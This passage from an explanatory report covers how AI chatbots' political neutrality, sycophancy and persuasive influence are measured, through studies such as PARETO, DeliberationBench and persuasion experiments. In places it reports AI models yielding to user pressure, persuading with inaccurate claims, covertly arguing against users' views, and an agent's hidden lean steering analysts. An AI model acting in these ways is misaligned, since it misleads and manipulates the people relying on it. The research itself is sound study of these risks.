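| A request for the case for current access, with either opinion | Makes a case that this camp accepts, equally strong for both users |
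| Insistence after a balanced answer | Keeps its assessment and explains why |
| A relevant new fact after a balanced answer | Revises the part that the fact affects |

The second row yields a concession score, which is the share of answers that favour expansion when the user supports it minus the share when the user opposes it. If those shares are 70% and 30%, the score is 40 points, and a model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0. The third row measures fidelity, which members of the camp judge. Evaluators should report both scores, because a model that refuses every request to argue a case could still have a perfect concession score of 0.

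The last two rows show whether a model changes its assessment because it was given a reason. A model that does so after 60% of insistent messages and 65% of relevant new facts is responding almost entirely to pressure. One insistent message may also be too mild a test. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a benchmark that continues the pressure for up to five turns and records when the model first gives in.

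A message such as "just agree with me" could be a request or pressure, so the test should follow it with a neutral question in the same conversation, such as what the main positions are and what the evidence supports. If the answer matches the one in the first row, the model wrote what the user wanted without changing its assessment. If the answer no longer mentions the worry about deliveries, the model has given in.

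Researchers should repeat the test with casual and formal wording and across many disputes. They would need about 390 conversations per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of answers that favour one side.

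## Political neutrality as equal approval from opposing sides

A chatbot can ignore each user's opinion and still favour one side. If it argues for a broad expansion of car-free streets to everyone who asks, its concession score is a perfect 0, but residents who want to keep current access have good reason to distrust it. Companies and governments usually treat this as a problem of political neutrality. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed a definition of neutrality in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and tested it on 7,434 Americans.

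### Trust across sides

Stray and colleagues first asked what neutrality is for, and took an answer from research on mediation. Mediators stay neutral so that both sides keep trusting them. For AI, the equivalent aim is that people who disagree trust and use the same source of information. The team prefers this to each camp having its own chatbot, because a divided public would find every other dispute harder to resolve. They accept that some AI systems should be advocates, as long as several widely trusted ones exist too.

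Trust across sides is a fifth aim, separate from understanding, persuasion, voice and collective decision-making. People can trust a chatbot without being able to state the other camp's case, and two camps that trust the same chatbot may still decide badly. Voice is the closest of the four, since people tend to distrust a source that leaves them out. But a separate chatbot for each camp could give everyone a voice and still leave the camps without a shared source. The best evidence of trust across sides would be people from every camp still using the same chatbot months later, even after it has told them something unwelcome.

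*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Some people would instead define a neutral chatbot as one that never changes anyone's mind, but Stray explains why this fails. A developer could train a model until its conversations had no effect on how people intend to vote, but the model would then have to hide or argue against any fact persuasive enough to change their vote. For example, an undecided voter would never hear about a traffic study that would change their mind.

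### How maximum equal approval works

Stray called this principle maximum equal approval. The 2026 paper defines it in two steps. The first is to find the Pareto frontier, the set of answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap,

|*s*₁ − *s*₂|

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores. Suppose that supporters and opponents of car-free streets rate six answers from 0 to 1.

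| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Argues for expansion | 0.80 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B. Leans towards expansion | 0.75 | 0.58 | Yes |
| C. Makes both cases fully | 0.68 | 0.68 | Yes |
| D. Leans against expansion | 0.60 | 0.74 | Yes |
| E. Argues against expansion | 0.46 | 0.80 | Yes |
| F. Offers a vague compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 | No |

Answers C and F each get equal approval from the two sides, but both sides prefer C, so F is not on the frontier. C has maximum equal approval. A refusal to answer would probably fail in the same way as F, because it favours neither side but leaves both dissatisfied.

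A weakness of this definition is that the result depends on how generously each side rates. If opponents distrusted AI and rated every answer 0.15 lower, C would score 0.68 and 0.53, while D would score 0.60 and 0.59. D would then count as the neutral answer, even though neither text had changed. A side could therefore pull answers towards its own position by rating every answer low.

### What both sides approved

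Stray and colleagues chose 20 American disputes that are mainly about values, such as abortion, deportation and school vouchers. For each dispute they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered each question in their usual way. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for the policy, one against it, and a balanced one that condensed both cases into paragraphs of equal length. This produced 1,600 answers of about 150 words each.

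Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response." The dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The table gives average approval, where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues with maximum equal approval (of 20) |
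|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, by GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

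The two sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally. Each side rated them six points lower than answers that argued its own case, a drop of about 8%. Those six points are 22% of the 27-point gap between ratings of answers for one's own side and answers for the other. The drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services.

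Stray and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about an issue can often agree on a good answer. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is a modest result, because 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement. The small loss in ratings also doesn't show that people would stay with a balanced chatbot, because no participant chose between two answers. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a chatbot that agrees with them, most of them could still switch.

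For four of the five models, liberals approved of the usual answers more than conservatives did, by 6 to 12 points. A general distrust of AI among conservatives probably doesn't explain this gap, since they approved of the balanced answers as much as liberals did. On school vouchers and hate speech, however, most models' usual answers got higher approval from the conservative side.

Judged by average lean alone, Grok would have been the most neutral of the five, but its average was almost perfectly even only because its lean changed from issue to issue. Liberals approved of its answers on abortion more than conservatives did, while conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation. Its answers reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues.

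The averages across all 20 issues are more reliable than the results for single issues. About 19 people read each answer, too few to find the best answer to a particular question, so the team pooled the ten questions on each issue. This gives roughly 93 readers per side for each type of answer. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's average is uncertain by about ±0.06, which is enough to change which type of answer the two sides rate most equally.

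PARETO's 150-word limit may also make models look less balanced than they would in longer answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun of a Washington Post test that had limited answers to 30 words. Without the limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the test's special instructions it fell to 34%.

Participants strongly disliked balanced answers in 4% of readings, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. But when participants explained their ratings, 45% of those who strongly disliked a balanced answer complained that it was one-sided, according to a model that sorted the comments. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. One participant rejected the idea of balance on school vouchers, writing that there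 were "not two sides of this coin."

### Ratings that move together

The statements participants rated seem to correspond to different aims. "This AI response includes my view" is about voice, and "The AI did a good job of summarizing this issue" is close to understanding. Statements about fairness and bias concern legitimate persuasion, and two statements about trusting and using the AI concern trust across sides. Yet people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, and all the correlations were moderate to strong after the team reversed the scores for bias.

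Stray and colleagues infer that all the statements measure a single underlying attitude. Earlier research on news found that readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness also rose and fell together. Researchers studying trust can therefore use approval as a proxy for it, but the overlap makes it hard to tell which aim an answer serves. A reader who likes an answer may agree with every favourable statement about it, so a high rating for the summary is weak evidence that the reader understood the issue. The ratings of felt representation in OvertonBench may have the same problem.

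The correlations still don't prove that the aims coincide. Participants rated the statements about each answer on one screen, which encourages consistent ratings. The answers also differed mainly in which side they favoured, so participants had little reason to rate one statement differently from another. Even so, people apparently distinguished between liking an answer and considering it fair. Their approval was about 8% lower for a balanced answer than for one favouring their own side, but their fairness ratings were at most 2% lower.

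Researchers could test this with answers that serve one aim and fail another. For example, an answer might accurately describe the shopkeeper's worry about deliveries but misstate the case for expansion. A shopkeeper who knows the dispute should rate it high for inclusion and low for its summary. If shopkeepers rate it high for both, researchers will have to test understanding directly.

### Other tests of neutrality

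Several other tests use different standards. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans which way answers leaned, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each evaluated their own models. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) compared six models before Sweden's September 2026 election.

| Test | Who judges | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| PARETO | People on each side of an issue | Both sides approve equally, and as much as possible |
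| Perceived slant | American readers | Readers see no lean towards either party |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | A language model | Opposite requests get equally good help |
| OpenAI's bias evaluation | A language model | The answer shows none of five kinds of bias |
| Meta's evaluation | Meta | Refusals are rare and even, and few answers lean strongly |
| Swedish study | A language model | No pass mark; the team looked for consistent leanings and for the nearest party |

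Poole-Dayan and colleagues took the scores they compared with coverage from the study of perceived slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 comparisons of answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, although Stanford GSB reports that this pattern was clear on only 18 of the 30 questions. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived lean.

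A vague compromise that represents nobody could pass this test. The test also places every dispute on a line between two parties. In PARETO, opinions on the death penalty and trade unions were largely unrelated to that line, and most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of opposite requests, such as one asking for an argument that a health law strengthens healthcare and another asking for an argument that the law weakens it. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A model judges whether both requests got equally detailed help, whether the answers acknowledged counterarguments, and whether the chatbot refused. Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

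These scores depend on which model judges the answers. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, from Anthropic, compares Claude's verdicts with GPT-5's on 250 pairs of requests. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. The two judges differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Anthropic has also instructed Claude to be able to pass the ideological Turing test, but the paired prompts can't show that it does, because nobody from the opposing side rates the arguments.

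Llama 4 did much better on Meta's own measures. According to interest.co.nz, the model refused 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for its predecessor, and fewer than 1% of its responses showed unequal refusals. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports that Meta's stated goal was a model that can "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue." Refusal rates are weak evidence of that ability, since a model can answer every question and still argue one side badly.

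OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded from five political angles. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing without good reason

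The worst average bias score among the four models was 0.138, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias, and answers to such questions also won less approval in PARETO.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, almost 10% of those responses could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

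The Swedish study tested writing tasks instead of direct questions, using a method from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026). Bruinsma and colleagues combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech, and with neutral, positive and negative wording, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts, and the team had not finished checking its labels against human ones. With neutral wording, most of GPT's texts were neutral or mixed on 77 of the 107 proposals, while most of Grok's gave only supporting arguments on 50.

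However, the wording intended to be neutral sometimes assumed a side. One example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Such wording may help explain why no model mostly opposed any of the proposals.

The team also placed models and parties on a scale from −2 to +2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the results as evidence of moderation. The distances are poor evidence for that because the party positions never include 0, the neutral point. A model that stayed neutral on everything would be 1 point from a party that always answered mildly and 2 points from a party that always answered strongly, so it would look closest to the mildest party even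 if it agreed with none of them.

Single issues are more informative. On whether to introduce a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the other models averaged +0.83. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03.

### The US government's neutrality rules

In July 2025 the US government made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. Under the executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, models should be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

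Companies didn't know how to comply. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) described the requirements as still unclear that October. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall, who worked on the study of perceived slant, criticizes the government for not explaining how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. When Anthropic published its own test, it wrote that there was "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

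In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to collect documents from sellers, such as usage policies and model descriptions. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relied mainly on disclosure rather than a required test score.

The order's second principle concerns what developers intend, but all the tests above measure what models write. A model could lean left because of its training data without any developer having intended it, so a low score on one of these tests would not prove a breach. A seller could meet the principle with a model like GPT-5.4, whose usual answers scored 12 points lower with conservatives than with liberals.

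### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues go further in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025). They argue that people judge neutrality from their own standpoint, and that training data, design choices and users' own behaviour all introduce bias. Even a short answer about car-free streets has to name the policy, and "opening streets to people" and "closing streets to traffic" favour different camps. Refusing to answer avoids choosing between these phrases but withholds information, which can also help one side. Bruinsma and colleagues cite the paper for the related point that neutrality has several meanings, some of them incompatible.

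Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose ways for developers to approximate it. A single answer can present several reasonable views or include a statement of its leaning. Developers can apply the same rules to every political request across a whole system. A market can include models with different leanings, though that would work against the common source that Stray and colleagues want.

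Maximum equal approval is also an approximation of neutrality. Stray and colleagues agree that an answer to a controversial question can hardly avoid taking some view, but their method can tell which of two answers is closer to neutral. The method is a good reply to the claim that neutrality is too subjective to measure, because it uses people's subjective judgments as its data. It still requires political choices, since someone has to define the sides and decide that their approval should count equally.

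Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the advantage of the stronger one. The paper replies that equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one, and that the two sides often dispute which of them is weaker. The drawback is that if 5% of residents count as a side, an answer must please them as much as it pleases the other 95%.

Opposing sides can also approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. Such objections would not catch an error that suits everyone. If an answer wrongly said that the city could meet every camp's demands at no cost, neither supporters nor opponents would have much reason to complain.

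### Views that belong to neither side

PARETO's participants had to choose one of two positions on each issue, which for gun control were stricter measures and broad gun rights. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six opinion groups on almost the same question, so average approval on each of two sides can hide a lot of dissatisfaction.

The same would happen with car-free streets if researchers asked only whether people support expansion. The 50% who want a broad expansion and the 30% who want exemptions would form one side. Suppose an answer never mentions exemptions, and those who want a broad expansion rate it 0.80 while those who want exemptions rate it 0.50. The side's average is 0.69, about as high as the balanced answers scored in PARETO, even though the answer omits the position of nearly two in five of the side's members.

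Stray and colleagues suggest using public opinion data to identify the sides. They would choose a number of positions, *k*, and use a method that guarantees representation to any group that holds similar views and makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With three positions, the threshold is 33%, so neither the exemptions camp nor the shopkeeper's 20% is guaranteed representation. With four, the exemptions camp qualifies, and with five, the shopkeeper's camp does too. But a 150-word answer would then have only about 30 words for each position.

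An easier improvement would be to let participants say that neither position fits them, and to report that group's approval separately. If both sides approved of an answer but this group didn't, developers would know that the answer was neutral only between the two positions the researchers had offered.

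## How AI changes people's minds, compared with public deliberation

Approval ratings can't show whether a chatbot is pushing a view, as the undecided voter worries, because people can approve of an answer without changing their minds and can be persuaded by one they dislike. To find out, researchers have to measure opinion change against a control group.

### How far one conversation moves people

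*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models instructed to argue for set positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes, and the average shift was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

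The team also varied the models' size, training and instructions. The changes that made models most persuasive usually made them less accurate.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | Fell by 12.5 points |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | Fell by 2.2 points |
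| An instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Rose with size when later training was the same |

Tailoring the arguments to each person added only 0.4 points. The number of checkable claims mattered more, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracies may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent facts lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive.

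*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for being persuasive. They moved people 8.3 points, and the models moved people 4.6 points more than that. Practising against the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. They matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and limited it to about 55 words per reply, down from 294. These limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

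The AI also changed behaviour more than humans did. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after their appeals.

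For anyone who wants influence to be legitimate, the accuracy results are more worrying than the size of the shifts. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how many of the claims were false (0.05). In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and found no consistent advantage for the truth. But instructing the models to give only accurate information made their case for the conspiracies much less persuasive. Developers can therefore give the truth an advantage that readers' own judgment doesn't reliably give it.

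### Influence in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers had told the models to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

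Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasive power that models show in studies has not carried over to the real world.

The result is less reassuring about a chatbot that leans the same way with everyone. The covert chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so across a whole population many of the shifts would have cancelled out. But a chatbot that moved every user one point in the same direction could decide a close vote.

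Hidden influence can also be much stronger when people have no firm opinion and are relying on an AI to do the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent that leaned towards one of two defensible options at each of four decisions. A coin flip decided each lean, but the analysts followed it 86% of the time. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A residents' panel that asked a chatbot to analyse traffic data might be influenced in a similar way.

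Models may also shift opinions even when they haven't been told to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a summary of research by Shu, Karell and colleagues, reports that chatbots' ordinary answers to simple questions about historical events can influence people's social and political opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that people's attitudes moved towards the slant of AI summaries in search results, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the page.

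However, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no such influence in three-minute conversations. They had 1,523 Americans discuss proposals with models that leaned left or right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. When the models weren't told to argue a side, they did not detectably move people towards the models' leanings. The test looked for an average shift to the left or right, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of influence. If people came to support one conservative proposal more and another less, the two changes could cancel out.

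### Deliberative polls as a standard

The undecided voter can't learn from any of these measurements whether a shift in opinion was justified. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposed judging AI influence by comparing it with how people's opinions change in a deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

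The benchmark uses these polls in four steps.

1. For each of 65 policy proposals, the researchers take the average change in opinion in one of four American deliberative polls, which had 2,460 participants in total between 2019 and 2023.
2. They ask new participants for their opinions on the proposals within one of 12 topics.
3. They assign each person at random to one of six models. Three-quarters of them discuss the topic with it, and the rest, the control group, talk to it about travel.
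4. They survey everyone again and check whether the proposals that gained support in the polls also gained support after the AI conversations.

Of the 65 proposals, 29 concern American politics, such as taxes, climate and voting rules. The other 36 concern chatbots themselves, including six about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on. The researchers told the models only to keep their own names and makers secret, and encouraged participants to use the chatbot as a partner for exploring their views.

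The experiment had 4,088 participants. Those who discussed a policy topic talked for an average of ten minutes.

| Result | American politics | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| People who said the discussion changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Average size of a person's change, in either direction (0–10 scale) | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| Relationship with the changes in the polls, after discussing the topic | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.01 |
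| Relationship with the changes in the polls, after discussing travel | *p* = 0.46 | *p* = 0.26 |

A *p*-value of 0.02 means that if there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong 2% of the time. So Hewitt and colleagues have good evidence that opinions tended to change in similar directions in the polls and the AI conversations. The *p*-values don't measure how close the match was, and random error in both sets of averages would make the match look weaker than it is.

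The comparison with the travel conversations doesn't establish that discussing the topic made the difference. The control group was a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a real relationship would have been harder to detect. The researchers would need to test whether the relationship was significantly stronger in the discussion group.

The six models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had similar effects on opinion. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

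### Similar directions, but no less polarization

The AI conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions grew by about 0.1 points on the 0–10 scale, whereas the deliberative polls had reduced it by 0.13. This growth was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (*p* = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03).

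Both findings can be true because the benchmark compares average opinions. Suppose equal numbers of people support and oppose car-free streets, and they rate the policy from 0 to 10.

| | Opponents' average | Supporters' average | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| After a deliberative poll | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| After AI conversations | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 5 |

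The AI conversations and the poll both raised overall support by half a point, but the poll brought supporters and opponents closer together, while the conversations only made supporters more enthusiastic.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference in polarization, since a chatbot may be more agreeable than a political opponent, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing and meets people who disagree, while each chatbot user has a private conversation shaped by their own questions.

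### Whether deliberative polls change minds for good reasons

The benchmark rests on the assumption that people in deliberative polls change their minds for good reasons. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Deliberative polls seem well designed for persuasion in this sense. The random sample stops one camp from filling the room with its supporters, and participants can challenge experts from both sides. Hewitt and colleagues also cite research showing that participants learn facts about the issues.

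But people can learn facts and change their opinions without the facts causing the change. A resident might learn how shops receive deliveries and then support car-free streets because the most likeable person in the group did. The briefings could also be biased, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, because experts have to decide what to include. If a briefing omitted the worry about deliveries, the poll might shift opinion towards expansion, and a chatbot that made the same omission would then score well.

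A shared political leaning could also produce a match. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were to the left of the average strong Democrat on climate and government spending. If a poll moved people to the left on these issues, for good reasons or bad, a left-leaning chatbot could produce the same shift without helping anyone think.

Organisers could test the assumption directly by running two polls on the same question, each with briefings written by a different team that included people from every camp. If opinion moved in different directions in the two polls, the choice of material would matter more than the deliberation. Organisers could also check whether participants who learned the most changed their opinions the most, and whether people could explain their new opinions with reasons they hadn't known before.

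Hewitt and colleagues argue against training models to match the polls. A chatbot might produce the same changes in opinion by very different means, and training would reward it for moving people in a known direction whether it used evidence or flattery. A chatbot might also sometimes inform people better than a poll did, and penalizing it for diverging would then be a mistake. The researchers instead suggest using the benchmark to monitor models and investigating large differences individually, especially those that benefit the model's developer. Even for monitoring, the polls need regular updating; the team left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

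### What a second viewpoint should add

A campaign that wants to make the best case for its position values viewpoint diversity only as a means of persuasion. Its leaflet should mention and answer the worry about deliveries if doing so wins over more people than leaving it out. The campaign can test this by sending versions with and without the passage to random groups of residents.

If the aim is legitimate influence, a second viewpoint should make readers' conclusions depend less on which side the chatbot happens to favour. This requires comparable substance on both sides. Because including more claims makes a case much more persuasive, an answer with ten facts in favour of expansion and three against could push readers one way even if all 13 were true.

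Aldahoul and colleagues come closest to testing this. For each proposal, people talked to a chatbot that argued one side, one told to present both sides, or one told only to stay on topic. A control group had no conversation. Chatbots told to argue a side shifted attitudes by 10.6 percentage points compared with those told only to stay on topic. People who heard both sides were about as likely as the control group to take the conservative position (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no difference), though the uncertainty range of 0.84 to 1.27 means a modest shift is still possible.

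An average near zero could mean that the balanced chatbot changed nobody's mind, or that it moved equal numbers of people in opposite directions. The researchers asked for opinions only after each conversation, so they could not see how individuals had changed. Three minutes may also be too short to explain both sides well.

Another way to present both sides is to have two chatbots argue against each other. Each can answer the other's points, which a single summary might not do, but the more persuasive chatbot may win regardless of which side has the better arguments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Using one model for both sides would not remove the problem, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025)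 reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs.

A fuller experiment would give some people a one-sided case, some a balanced answer and some a debate between two chatbots. Half of the one-sided group would read only the case for expansion, and the other half only the case against. In the other two groups, half would read the case for expansion first and half would read it second. If reading a second viewpoint offsets the influence of the first, the two halves of the balanced group should end up with more similar opinions than the two halves of the one-sided group.

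### Measuring strength, accuracy and persistence

Equal strength can be measured with three groups, which read the case for a policy, the case against it, or something unrelated. If *A*, *B* and *C* are their average levels of support afterwards, then

strength of the case for = *A* − *C*

strength of the case against = *C* − *B*

Suppose support is 59 in the first group, 45 in the second and 50 in the control group. The case for the policy then has a strength of 9 points and the case against has a strength of 5, a difference of 4. If support has a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for earlier opinions, researchers need about 1,180 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

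Aldahoul and colleagues found some sign that conservative arguments were more persuasive than liberal ones. Conservative arguments multiplied the odds that people would take the conservative side by 2.16, while liberal arguments multiplied the odds for the liberal side by about 1.5. By a rough calculation, this difference is borderline statistically significant. The arguments for each side also came from different models, so the gap may reflect the models rather than the arguments.

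A model can argue the two sides with unequal strength without being unfair. One side may have better evidence, or most people may already agree with one side and have little room to move further toward it. Researchers could check whether the model is responsible by having each camp's own advocates argue its case to similar people. If the advocates also score 9 and 5, the difference probably comes from the arguments or the audience. If they score 7 and 7, the model is making one side's case worse than it could.

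Researchers should also check accuracy separately for each side. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), a commentary in *Nature*, reports that chatbots make less accurate claims when they support right-wing positions. The cases for two sides could therefore be equally persuasive only because one contains more false claims, so equal persuasiveness alone would be a poor measure of fairness.

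A test should measure how sure people are as well as which side they favour. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with chatbots designed to strengthen or weaken people's existing views. The chatbots reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. A balanced answer might similarly leave people on the same side but less certain, and a yes-or-no question would miss that.

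The two aims require different results from the same measurements.

| Measure | Making the best case | Keeping influence legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Towards the campaign's position | No required direction, but similar whichever case comes first |
| Strength | As high as possible for one side | Each case persuades about as well as that camp's own advocates do |
| Accuracy | High enough that the case survives checking | High, and similar on both sides |
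| Persistence | The change lasts until the vote | The change survives a good reply from the other side |

A month after the conversation, the researchers would also test whether participants' new opinions survive counterarguments. They would show participants the strongest case against their new opinion, written by people who hold the opposing view, and survey them again. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of conversations that promoted conspiracy theories. If a resident who read a one-sided answer returns to their original opinion after hearing about deliveries, the first change probably depended on what the chatbot left out.

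## AI-written statements on behalf of a group

Even after a fair discussion of car-free streets, a residents' panel needs someone to write a proposal before it can vote. Whoever drafts it decides which worries to mention and how to word them. Language models can now write such texts from many people's opinions, and researchers have developed two approaches. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, writes one statement that the whole group might endorse. Generative social choice, from researchers at Harvard and Cornell, produces several statements that may contradict one another, so that every large enough subgroup gets one close to its own view.

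### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained two language models to act like a mediator who meets each person privately. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question.

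1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The first model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. The second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same rule picks the group's initial statement.
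6. Each member privately criticises that statement, and the system drafts revised versions that take the criticisms into account.
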